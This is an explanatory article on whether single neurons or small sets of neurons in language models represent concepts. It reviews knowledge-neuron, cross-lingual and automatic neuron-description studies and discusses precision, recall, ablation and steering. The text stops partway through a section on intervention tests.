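# Can neuron-level explanations represent broad, human-like concepts in language models?

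## What would it mean for a neuron to represent a concept?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numbers, which training adjusts automatically and nobody labels. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers do. In one long-standing approach, researchers study the network's smallest working parts, its neurons, to find out what each one responds to and what changes when someone alters it. They have matched neurons in this way to concrete things such as a fact, a word or a city. Some also claim to have found neurons for broader concepts, including hate, gender stereotypes, emotions and values.

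A neuron-level explanation is a claim that a particular neuron, or a listed set of neurons, represents a concept or produces a behaviour. Such a claim can mean several different things, some much easier to establish than others.

### What a neuron does

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream, which is a list of perhaps a thousand or several thousand numbers. The model's layers run in sequence, and each one reads the residual stream and adds its output back in. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. Feed-forward layers process each token separately and hold about two-thirds of the model's parameters.

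Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the output of a feed-forward layer as a sum with one term per neuron. With the constants included, the sum is:

FF(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b, where aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ + cᵢ)

Here x is the residual stream at one token, after a rescaling step. Neuron i has an input vector kᵢ and an output vector vᵢ, both fixed after training. The product x · kᵢ is large when the residual stream points the same way as kᵢ. The layer adds a constant cᵢ to this product and applies the function f to the sum, which gives the neuron's activation, aᵢ. In the simplest case, ReLU, f turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With ReLU, if x · kᵢ + cᵢ is 2.5, the layer adds 2.5 times vᵢ to the residual stream, and if it is −3, the neuron adds nothing. The layer also adds a constant b for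 every input.

The input vector determines when the neuron fires, and the output vector determines how firing changes the model's state. Geva and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron whose input vector matches text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and whose output vector favours the next word "while". Their model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 65,536 in all. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses essentially the same formula and states that a layer usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Some newer models, including Llama 3, use a gated version in which the activation is a product of two such quantities, but the layer's output is still a weighted sum of output vectors.

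Researchers intervene on a neuron by changing aᵢ. Ablation removes the neuron's contribution by setting the activation to zero or to an average value. Steering raises or lowers activations to push the model's output towards or away from a concept.

One reason to hope that single neurons mean something is that the function f acts on each neuron separately. This makes neurons natural axes for the layer's computation, unlike the individual numbers in the residual stream. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) give this as their reason for searching among neurons. In the residual stream, researchers look for directions. A direction is a weighted combination of many dimensions of the model's state, treated as one unit, much as "north-east" combines north and east. Every output vector vᵢ is a direction in the residual stream.

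Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, complicate this hope. The leading explanation for them is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Geva and colleagues had graduate students read the 25 training passages that most strongly activated each of 160 sampled neurons. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Some of those patterns will have been closely related, so 3.6 is not a count of separate meanings, but the result still makes it a poor default to assume that each neuron has only one meaning.

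### Concrete, abstract and socially loaded concepts

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays identifiable across contexts. This definition allows for concepts that a network uses but that have no name in any human language. The claims about hate or fairness concern concepts that people already have, and it is easier to say what counts as an example of some of these than of others.

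A concrete concept has instances that someone can point to, such as a cat, a table or Paris. An abstract concept, such as justice or availability, has no single thing that people can perceive. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) summarises psychological work on how people understand abstract words. When volunteers list whatever an abstract noun brings to mind, their answers fall into a few categories: sensations and movements, emotions and inner states, social situations, and plain word associations. The mix for a given word is very stable across groups of people. Emotion words rely more on bodily feeling than other abstract words do. Psychologists also rate words on graded scales for qualities like these, so abstractness is a matter of degree.

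A neuron that responds to surface wording could detect mentions of Paris quite well, because they share the city's name and often related words such as "France" and "Seine". It could hardly detect unfairness, because instances of unfairness may share no vocabulary at all. A rigged exam, a biased judge and a sibling's larger slice of cake are similar only in meaning.

Language models may not group instances of an abstract concept as people do. Chlapanis and colleagues gave the listing task to 21 language models and compared how often each family of answers came up for each word. No model's profile correlated with the human one above 0.37, while the correlation between groups of people exceeded 0.9. The models relied more on word association and less on emotion than people did. They did far better when asked directly to rate nouns on dimensions such as emotion and morality, where the best reached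 about 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.89. These are measurements of output, so they don't establish what any neuron does, but they suggest that a model can have the information behind a human concept without organising its ordinary use of the word around it.

Socially loaded concepts add a further difficulty because people dispute their boundaries on moral or political grounds. For example, a newspaper might quote a slur to report on a trial, members of a group might use a slur among themselves, or a speaker might make a sweeping claim about immigrants that one listener hears as hatred and another as an opinion about policy. Two careful readers can agree on every fact about these cases and still disagree about which are hate speech. People can look up whether Lyon is a city, but no comparable authority exists for hate, sexism or fairness, so there is no agreed list of instances against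 which to check a neuron.

Every study therefore needs a stand-in for the concept, usually a labelled dataset or a list of words. For *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built datasets for the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They wrote a definition of each concept and gave it to a language model, which produced pairs of short texts with a shared sentence pattern, one with the concept present and one with it absent. They used a second prompt to have the model relabel every text, and refined that prompt until the labels matched more than 90% of at least 360 examples labelled by people. They kept only pairs whose two texts received opposite labels, which left 10,270 examples for democracy.

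The datasets were built carefully, and matched pairs stop a detector from succeeding on sentence structure alone. But the people who labelled by hand followed the same written definition as the model, so their agreement shows that the definition can be applied consistently, not that it captures what democracy is. Someone with another view of democracy would have built a different dataset. The four datasets were used to train detectors on the residual stream, not to find neurons, but the problem is the same for both. A word list is cruder still because it replaces the concept with a vocabulary, so a neuron that matches a list of slurs could miss every hateful sentence written in polite words.

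When testing whether a neuron represents a concept, the counter-examples matter as much as the examples. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with politicians. A neuron for anything political will pass as a neuron for politicians if the dataset contrasts politicians' names with other people's names, and a neuron for people in general will pass if it contrasts them with random tokens. Similarly, if a dataset contrasts hate speech with encyclopaedia sentences, a neuron for swearing or for any mention of a minority would look like a hate neuron.

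### Selectivity

Given a stand-in for the concept, the most basic test is selectivity, or how far the neuron is active on instances of the concept and inactive elsewhere. Its two measures are precision, the share of the neuron's firings that fall on instances of the concept, and recall, the share of the concept's instances on which the neuron fires.

Suppose a text of a million tokens contains 20,000 that belong to hateful passages, and a neuron fires on 1,000 tokens, 900 of them from those passages. Then 90% of the tokens it fires on are hateful, but it fires on only 4.5% of the hateful tokens.

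| | Hateful tokens | Other tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Neuron is silent | 19,100 | 979,900 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 900 / 1,000 = 0.90, and recall is 900 / 20,000 = 0.045. The neuron misses more than 95% of the hateful tokens, but someone who reads only its firings could mistake it for a general hate neuron, because nine in ten of them are on hateful tokens. It is a good detector of something narrower, perhaps one slur or one stock phrase. Gurnee and colleagues read high precision with low recall as a hint that the neuron tracks a more specific feature than the one the researcher was looking for, such as French nouns rather than French. Low precision with high recall suggests a polysemantic neuron or a more general feature.

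Real networks produce the same pattern. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Of the 60 images that most strongly activated one of its units, 59 showed monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. But the image set held 1,241 monarch butterflies, so recall at that threshold was 0.05, and the unit did not respond at all to 72 of them. With the threshold lowered to give the best balance between hits and false alarms, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else. AlexNet is an old image model, and its units may not resemble those of a language model, but in either kind of model a list of a neuron's strongest examples contains no information about recall.

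Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test data. Suppose another neuron fires on half of all hateful tokens and 5% of the rest. On a dataset split evenly between hateful and harmless tokens, its precision is 0.91. In the million-token text above, it fires on 10,000 hateful tokens and 49,000 others, so its precision is only 0.17. Many labelled datasets are balanced on purpose, so precision measured on one of them may be much higher than it would be on text where the concept is rare.

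Some studies avoid choosing an activation threshold by ranking all the examples by activation and computing average precision, which summarises precision at every level of recall. *ExpertLens* (2025) treats each neuron as a yes-or-no classifier and calls it an expert on a concept if its average precision exceeds a cut-off, which ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks units by the same score and keeps the top group. Low recall reduces average precision, so the invented hate neuron would score below 0.1 if the tokens that don't activate it were ranked in random order. The score also depends on the share of positive examples in the dataset. A neuron that ranks everything at random scores roughly that share, so 0.5 is chance on a balanced dataset but would be far above chance where only 2% of tokens are hateful.

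Studies also define "active" differently. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as firing when its activation is positive. *Psychological Concept Neurons* uses the value before the function f, at the last token of each sentence. Gurnee and colleagues use the value after f and sometimes average it over a whole passage. They note that this averaging makes a neuron for French nouns indistinguishable from one for French verbs. Scores from studies that measure activation differently are not directly comparable.

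### Responsibility

Selectivity is a correlation that concerns the input vector kᵢ and does not establish what the neuron's output does. Responsibility is the neuron's causal role in a behaviour, which researchers test by changing the neuron's activation and observing the model's output.

Ablation tests whether a neuron is necessary for a behaviour. If a model produces fewer hateful completions when a neuron is switched off, that behaviour depended partly on the neuron. Barez and colleagues score necessity as the fraction of performance lost to ablation, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.60 on some measure gives 0.25. They also ask for a control that ablates the same number of randomly chosen parts, because a drop could otherwise reflect general damage to the model. A null result is ambiguous too, since other neurons may carry the same information and compensate for the loss.

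Steering tests a kind of sufficiency, namely whether raising a neuron's activation produces a behaviour that would not otherwise occur. Barez and colleagues use "sufficiency" for a stricter test, in which the experimenter replaces the activity of every other part of the model with reference values and checks whether the named parts alone maintain the behaviour. A neuron could easily pass the steering test and fail this one. Steering can also mislead because, by the formula, a large artificial activation adds a large multiple of vᵢ to the residual stream, whatever kᵢ responds to. If the experimenter sets the activation far above any value that real text produces, the output may change dramatically and still reveal little about what the neuron normally does.

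A neuron's two vectors can have little to do with each other. A neuron that fires on hateful prompts might push the model towards a refusal. It would then pass a selectivity test for hate while steering the model away from hateful text. Geva and colleagues checked how often the word that a neuron's output vector promotes most matched the word that followed in the neuron's strongest training example. The rate was near zero in the lower ten layers and rose to 3.5% in the upper ones. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, and the test is strict, because it requires an exact match on one word and assumes that all layers encode words in the same way. Even so, there are a great many neurons whose effect nobody could predict from what activates them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) accordingly separates observational tests from interventions. It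 reports neurons whose descriptions partly predicted their activations, but no evidence that those neurons played the causal role described.

### Specificity and generality

An intervention on a neuron is specific if it affects the concept at issue and leaves the model's other abilities alone. If an intervention removes hateful text by wrecking the model's grammar, it explains nothing about hate. (In detection statistics, specificity means the share of non-instances on which a detector stays silent, which belongs under selectivity here.) Barez and colleagues divide the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If ablation moves the target by 0.30 and each of two controls by 0.05, specificity is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. How informative this score is depends on the controls. Fluency and arithmetic are easy controls for a supposed hate neuron.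 Showing that the label is wrong would take harder ones, such as anger, profanity, and neutral discussion of the same social groups.

A finding is general if it holds when the wording, dataset or language changes. Barez and colleagues propose a score that equals 1 when an intervention has the same effect on every paraphrase of a prompt. If the effect is 0.4 on one phrasing and zero on an equally common alternative, the score is 0.5. Changing the dataset matters most for socially loaded concepts, because the people who build each dataset decide what the concept covers. If a neuron selected on one hate-speech collection also works on a second collection labelled under different rules, the result is less likely to be an artefact of the first set of labels. Changing the language removes most of the shared vocabulary, so a neuron that still works is unlikely to have been responding to just a handful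 of English words.

### Three strengths of claim

The phrase "hate neuron" can cover three claims, and a paper can move between them without anyone noticing.

The strongest claim is that one neuron represents the concept. That neuron must have high precision and high recall, as well as a specific causal effect that holds up beyond the data researchers used to find the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the counterpart in neuroscience is local coding. Its best-known example is the brain cell that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The invented neuron above does not meet the recall requirement, since its recall is only 0.045.

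A more modest claim is that a listed set of neurons represents the concept together. Each neuron can then have low recall, since different neurons may cover different parts of the concept. Twenty-three neurons like the invented one would cover all 20,000 hateful tokens if their firings hardly overlapped. If all twenty-three responded to the same slur, the set would do barely better than one of them. Ranking neurons individually and keeping the best, as *ExpertLens* and *Psychological Concept Neurons* do, does not prevent this overlap. Gurnee and colleagues instead train a classifier that may use at most k neurons at once, and vary k to see how many the classifier needs. With either method, the claim is about the set and the rule for combining its members. A fair test uses examples that were not used to select the neurons, because among tens of thousands of neurons some will fit any dataset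 by luck.

The weakest claim, that some neurons contribute to the behaviour, is almost guaranteed to be true. Geva and colleagues found that a typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, so the layer's output summed hundreds of vectors at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron in it. Every active neuron with a non-zero output vector contributes something, so a contribution claim is informative only if it gives the size of the effect and compares it with the effect of ablating the same number of randomly chosen neurons. A large effect can be worth knowing about, for instance to someone who wants less hateful output, but every one of those neurons might also fire on unrelated topics such as cookery and football.

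## Do neurons account for concrete facts and word meanings?

Much of the search for neurons that represent hate or fairness borrows its methods from earlier work on concrete facts. Facts should be easier to study, because a researcher can immediately check whether changing a neuron turns a right answer into a wrong one.

### How the knowledge-neuron method works

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed that each fact is expressed by a handful of feed-forward neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. They studied BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. The version they used has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all.

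They write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). Leaving out the object gives a question, "The capital of Ireland is ___", and the model counts as knowing the fact if it fills the blank correctly. They then score each neuron at the blank with integrated gradients, a technique for dividing the credit for a network's output among its parts. Let P(z) be the probability of "Dublin" when the experimenter fixes the neuron's activation at z, and let a be its ordinary activation on this prompt. The score is:

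score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

P′ is the slope of P, or how fast the probability changes with the activation. The integral averages that slope as the activation rises from zero to a, and multiplying by a gives the total change in probability. In practice they approximate the integral with 20 steps. As written, the formula changes one neuron at a time, so the score equals P(a) − P(0), the probability lost when that neuron alone is set to zero. If "Dublin" has probability 0.60 normally and 0.52 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.08.

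Dai and colleagues keep the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score. Some of these will be involved in the sentence's grammar or a particular word in it, so they repeat the procedure on paraphrases, nearly nine per relation on average, and keep only neurons that recur across most of them. They began by requiring a neuron to recur in 70% of the paraphrases, then adjusted that threshold until the average number of neurons per fact fell between two and five. The final average of 4.13 is little evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts, because the procedure guaranteed an average in that range.

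### How large the effects were

Dai and colleagues ran the method on 27,738 facts covering 34 relations. For comparison, they also picked neurons by activation alone.

| | Chosen by score | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
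| Change in the answer's probability, activations set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The changes are relative, so a probability of 0.60 for "Dublin" would fall to about 0.43.

The suppression result is less impressive than it looks, because Dai and colleagues selected the neurons with a score that already measures how much the probability falls when a neuron is removed. The low overlap between the neurons for facts with different relations is more informative, because the selection method did not require it.

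They also tested the neurons on web text not used to select them. Mean activation was 0.485 on passages that mentioned both the subject and the object (with the object hidden), compared with 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the subject. Wording may explain some of this gap. The two passages that most activated the Dublin neurons both contained "the capital and largest city of Ireland". The two that activated them least mentioned Dublin and Ireland but not the word "capital", so a neuron for that word would produce the same ranking.

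To rewrite a fact, they changed the output vectors of its neurons, subtracting the model's vector for the old answer and adding eight times its vector for a new one. The new answer became the model's top answer in only 34.4% of cases, but it never did when they made the same edit to random neurons, so the choice of neurons mattered. Even a successful edit shows only that these neurons are a good place to influence the answer, since the old fact may have been stored elsewhere.

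Their best evidence of specificity comes from tests on whole relations. They erased the output vectors of the 20 neurons that recurred most often among birthplace facts. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 106.6% on birthplace prompts and by 1.1% on prompts about other relations. When they did the same for places of work, it rose by 141.2% on workplace prompts and by 10.1% on the others. They report no random-neuron control for this test, but the contrast is large.

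### The same method finds neurons for grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the method to grammar rather than facts, specifically the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. They used 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses".

BERT also has neurons linked to singular and plural determiners. The same neuron came up for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and another came up for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Suppressing the plural neuron also made "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not included those words. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which is more common before plural nouns but also grammatical before singular ones ("scattered rioting").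 Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects how often words occur together, which only resembles a rule of grammar.

Suppressing the neurons rarely changed which word BERT preferred. BERT had preferred the correct word in every sentence of the main test, and it still did so in 94.8% of them after suppression. The drops were even smaller for other sentence types. This can happen because an answer can lose 30% of its probability and still be well ahead of the next candidate. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which knowledge-neuron edits produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. They also show how much the tuning step matters, since at a fixed 70% threshold the average number of neurons per fact ranged from about 0.2 for one relation to about 10.5 for another.

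Niu and colleagues think feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", regularities about which words go together. People can often describe these patterns in linguistic terms, but the researchers deny that they amount to knowledge, because knowledge should survive rewording. They tested this with ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, which changes the weights of a feed-forward layer without targeting particular neurons. They used it to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but when a sentence began with "Ottawa", it still called Ottawa the capital of Canada. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

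The reversal failures alone are weak evidence, since a model that learned a fact in the ordinary way may be inconsistent about it too. ROME also changes far more than four neurons, so its failures bear only indirectly on Dai and colleagues' claim. The grammar result is a stronger objection. If the method returns a few neurons for "these horses" as readily as for the capital of Ireland, it detects neurons that promote the expected word, whatever makes that word expected, rather than neurons specific to facts.

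*Darkness Visible* (2026) takes this objection further, but its evidence is thin because the replication used only 20 prompts and a single layer. Eight neurons scored in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, the opposite of what Dai and colleagues found. The paper concludes that these neurons route information rather than store it. However, the top 20 were selected much less strictly than the roughly four neurons that survive the paraphrase filter, so the two results may not concern the same kind of neuron.

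### One fact, several sets of neurons

When one neuron is suppressed, others can compensate. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for such backups in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT. They found pairs of neurons where suppressing either one barely lowered the probability of the right answer, but suppressing both lowered it substantially. They call these degenerate knowledge neurons, after the biological term for different structures that can do the same job. Each neuron may also serve other facts, so it is more than a spare copy. The pairs also appeared in BERT and GPT-2, so they can't be explained simply by a multilingual model storing each fact once per language.

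The number of possible subsets doubles with every neuron added, so Chen and colleagues searched only for pairs. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) objects that a fact may need more than two neurons and that the connections between them matter. It extends the search to larger sets.

The original method would discard a neuron that has a perfect backup, however much that neuron contributes when the backup is off. Removing the neuron alone has no effect, so the formula above gives it a score of about zero.

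### The neurons change with the question

Dai and colleagues assumed that paraphrases of one fact share the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, checked this by locating neurons separately for each wording. They measured the share of a fact's neurons that were found for more than one wording, and used a cut-off on this share to classify facts as consistent or inconsistent.

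In Meta's Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts counted as inconsistent under all three locating methods, compared with 55% in Llama 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the cut-off, but the average shares are low on both sides of it. With Dai and colleagues' method on Llama 3, the average share was 0.03 for inconsistent facts and 0.16 for consistent ones. All three methods are variants of integrated gradients, so noise in that technique could account for some of the disagreement.

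Their editing experiments suggest that noise is only part of the explanation. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, erasing the neurons found for one wording scored 0.34 out of 1 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the score on the others to 0.40. But this larger set was no longer specific to the fact, since erasing it also raised perplexity on ordinary text by 105% and lowered the score for leaving unrelated answers alone from 0.90 to 0.50.

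Chen and colleagues propose that the neurons are specific to the query and that attention selects them. When they reduced the strongest attention scores, the neurons for the current question became less active, while other neurons barely changed. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) states a similar view in its title.

The best recent case for neurons concerns entities rather than whole facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) compares different questions about the same person or thing, whereas Dai and colleagues compared paraphrases of one fact. It reports that a few neurons in the early layers often give access to what the model can recall about an entity, though not for every entity and perhaps not as the only route. This is compatible with the query results, since a name could have fairly stable neurons even if the facts attached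 to it do not. But names are among the most concrete parts of language, and their spelling usually stays the same from one question to the next.

### Word meanings across languages

Changing the language removes much of that help from spelling. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) followed word meanings through the training of BLOOM, a family of multilingual models with public intermediate versions. They drew 200 word senses from WordNet, a database that lists each word's meanings. For each sense, they collected 100 to 1,000 sentences with the word used in that sense, plus 1,000 sentences from other senses. They used a translation model to translate all the sentences into the other languages, then ranked neurons by average precision within each language.

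Early in training, few of the top neurons for a sense in one language were also top neurons for that sense in another. By the end, a given pair of languages shared about 83 of the top 500, or a sixth, mostly in the middle layers. The smaller BLOOM model has roughly 100,000 feed-forward neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share two or three. The paper does not include the overlap between two unrelated senses, which would be a fairer comparison because some neurons may rank highly for many senses.

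Riemenschneider and Frank also took the 500 neurons for "earthquake" in Spanish, fixed them at their typical values for earthquake sentences, and let the model write freely. After 10,000 training steps, the model wrote about earthquakes in Spanish. After 400,000 steps, it wrote about them in English. English is the most common language in BLOOM's training data, so the switch of language is weak evidence by itself. It matters more that the text stayed on topic, but the paper supports this only with examples. It doesn't report how often this happened or compare the results with those from random neurons.

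To illustrate their hypothesis, they describe a model that at first represents "house", "casa" and "Haus" separately and later merges them into one concept of a dwelling. This example is not one of their results, and the only "house" among their 200 senses has WordNet's code for a group, as in a house of parliament, not a dwelling.

If the neurons for the three words were the same, they would be detecting more than one spelling, but the abstraction would still be modest. The three words name the same sort of building, so the model would only need to have learned that they are translations of each other. To recognise unfairness, a neuron would have to group a rigged exam with a biased judge. The BLOOM experiment could not test this kind of grouping because its sentences were chosen for containing the word in question, so no neuron had to detect joy, for example, in a sentence that didn't name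 it. The 200 senses include abstract ones such as joy, skepticism and governance, but the overlap figures average over all of them, so they don't show whether the abstract senses behave like "kitchen" and "bacterium".

Results for whole facts across languages are mixed. In multilingual BERT, *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* edited either the neurons shared by English and Chinese or each language's neurons in turn. The score was the change in the relevant answer divided by the change in an unrelated one. Editing the shared neurons scored higher on Chinese prompts (7.2 against 4.1) but lower on English ones (2.4 against 3.8).

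*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes a much larger claim. Across 20 models, the study identified neurons whose removal noticeably changes the output in all six languages tested. (It counts any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, which is broader than the usage here.) Removing these shared neurons badly damaged the models, while removing the same number at random had almost no effect. Newer models tended to have a higher proportion of them. This is good evidence that models use some of the same neurons for different languages. But the experiment measured damage by perplexity and didn't test any particular concept, so the shared neurons could be handling something as basic as where a sentence ends.

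### What abstract concepts inherit

The claim that small groups of neurons contribute to a model's answers about concrete facts is fairly secure. Dai and colleagues' edits worked far better on the neurons they selected than on random ones, and erasing one relation mostly left others intact. But it was already doubtful whether each fact has its own fixed set of neurons before anyone extended the idea to values or prejudice.

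*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) already uses Dai and colleagues' scoring method to find neurons for what it calls "normative knowledge about social bias", and strengthens them to make a model less biased. But the method tracks the probability of a correct word, and unfairness has no such word. A researcher can supply one by writing a sentence with a blank, and the score then measures support for that word in that sentence.

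The paraphrase filter is even harder to transfer to a broad concept like fairness. Rewordings of a sentence about a rigged exam would select neurons for rigged exams. Filtering across sentences about exams, judges and slices of cake would come closer to the concept, but few neurons may survive, because in Llama 3 even two wordings of the same fact often share almost no neurons. A researcher could loosen the threshold until a few neurons remain, but that would work for almost any set of sentences. Running the same search on sentences with no common concept would show how many neurons to expect by default.

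## How accurate are plain-language descriptions of neurons?

Automatic description uses a language model to describe what a given neuron responds to, whereas the knowledge-neuron method starts with a fact and searches for the neurons that support it. Researchers don't have to pick a concept in advance, so they could find a neuron for unfairness without looking for one. It is also practical to describe every neuron in a model this way. Researchers reuse the descriptions, for instance to label the parts of a circuit or to pick out neurons for human values, and any errors carry over into that work.

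### From activations to a description and a score

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL. They ran a large amount of text through GPT-2 XL and collected the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly. For each neuron, GPT-4 received a few of these excerpts, with the neuron's activation at every token, and wrote a short description of what they had in common. One description was "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s".

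To score a description, they gave it to GPT-4 again, this time in the role of a simulator. The simulator received the description and some new excerpts, but not the real activations, and guessed the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real values:

score = Σ(sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √[Σ(sₜ − s̄)² × Σ(aₜ − ā)²]

Here sₜ is the guess at token t, aₜ is the real activation, and s̄ and ā are their averages. The score is 1 if the guesses rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

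The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, as OpenAI acknowledged when it announced the work. The average score was 0.151, and well under 1% of the neurons reached 0.8. Feldhus and Kopf put the number of such neurons at about 1,000, while the count was 1,700 in a later test of the descriptions. OpenAI also acknowledged that the technique did worse on larger models and that people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4.

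*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research lab Transluce, improved on this. The team described all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Neurons in this model can have strongly negative activations as well as positive ones, so each neuron received two descriptions, one for each direction. For example, one neuron responded to "east" and "Eastern" in one direction and to places in the Pacific Northwest in the other. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each direction, and a specially trained simulator picked the one that best predicted the activations. The process cost about five cents per neuron.

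On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert, one of the paper's authors, could revise each description after seeing its score but tried only about three versions per neuron, while the pipeline tried 25. The pipeline is therefore competitive with a few minutes of expert work, which may be an easy standard to meet.

The score also depends heavily on the simulator. When Choi and colleagues replaced their trained simulator with a general-purpose model, the same descriptions averaged 0.38 and the expert's averaged 0.34. The trained simulator may be better at the task, but it learned from descriptions written by a similar system, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it could have picked up patterns no human reader would see. The rise from 0.151 to 0.61 shouldn't be read as a fourfold improvement, because the model, the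 text and the simulator all changed. Even a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activations (0.61 squared).

### Testing GPT-4's best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the original descriptions of 300 neurons, sampled from the 1,700 whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. Their results therefore cover only the method's highest-scoring descriptions.

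In the observational mode, the researchers checked whether each neuron fires on everything its description covers and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each one. The researchers then searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the words that triggered it fit the description. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

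On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the examples that fit its description, and only 50% of the examples that made it fire fit the description. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, because they treat the description as a predictor of the neuron. The terms swap for selectivity, which treats the neuron as a detector of the concept. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, where 1 is perfect. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's descriptions contained real information about their neurons.

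Descriptions often get more wrong than the exact boundary of a concept. A neuron described as responding to days of the week tended not to fire on them unless they followed the word "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another neuron, described as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", fired about as strongly on words for large ones, such as "drastic" and "enormous". The researchers inspected 100 descriptions by hand because the neurons fired on text outside them. At least six involved opposites of this kind. Most of the others involved a separate topic that was coherent but unrelated to the description, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons. Choi and colleagues likewise noticed that some "bible" neurons in Llama were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

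This test is arguably stricter than the original claim. Bills and colleagues said that a score above 0.8 meant the description accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity, whereas Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. On their test, the description "years" would do badly for a neuron that fired strongly on years but faintly on many other things. The lower threshold probably explains some of the errors, but not those for the minor-changes neuron, which responded about as strongly to words with the opposite meaning.

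They also tested whether several neurons with similar descriptions would do better together. For each description, they trained a simple classifier on the activations of N neurons, either those with the most similar descriptions or random ones from a single layer.

| Neurons combined | F1, similar descriptions | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
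| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, the descriptions hardly helped. A classifier can learn a lot about a concept from almost any 16 neurons, so if a set of neurons detects a concept well, that is poor evidence that each neuron's label is right.

### Descriptions and causal effects

In the intervention mode, Huang and colleagues tested whether the model uses neurons in the way their descriptions suggest. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, replacing its activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The score is the share of 256 prompt pairs in which the swap produces the expected answer.

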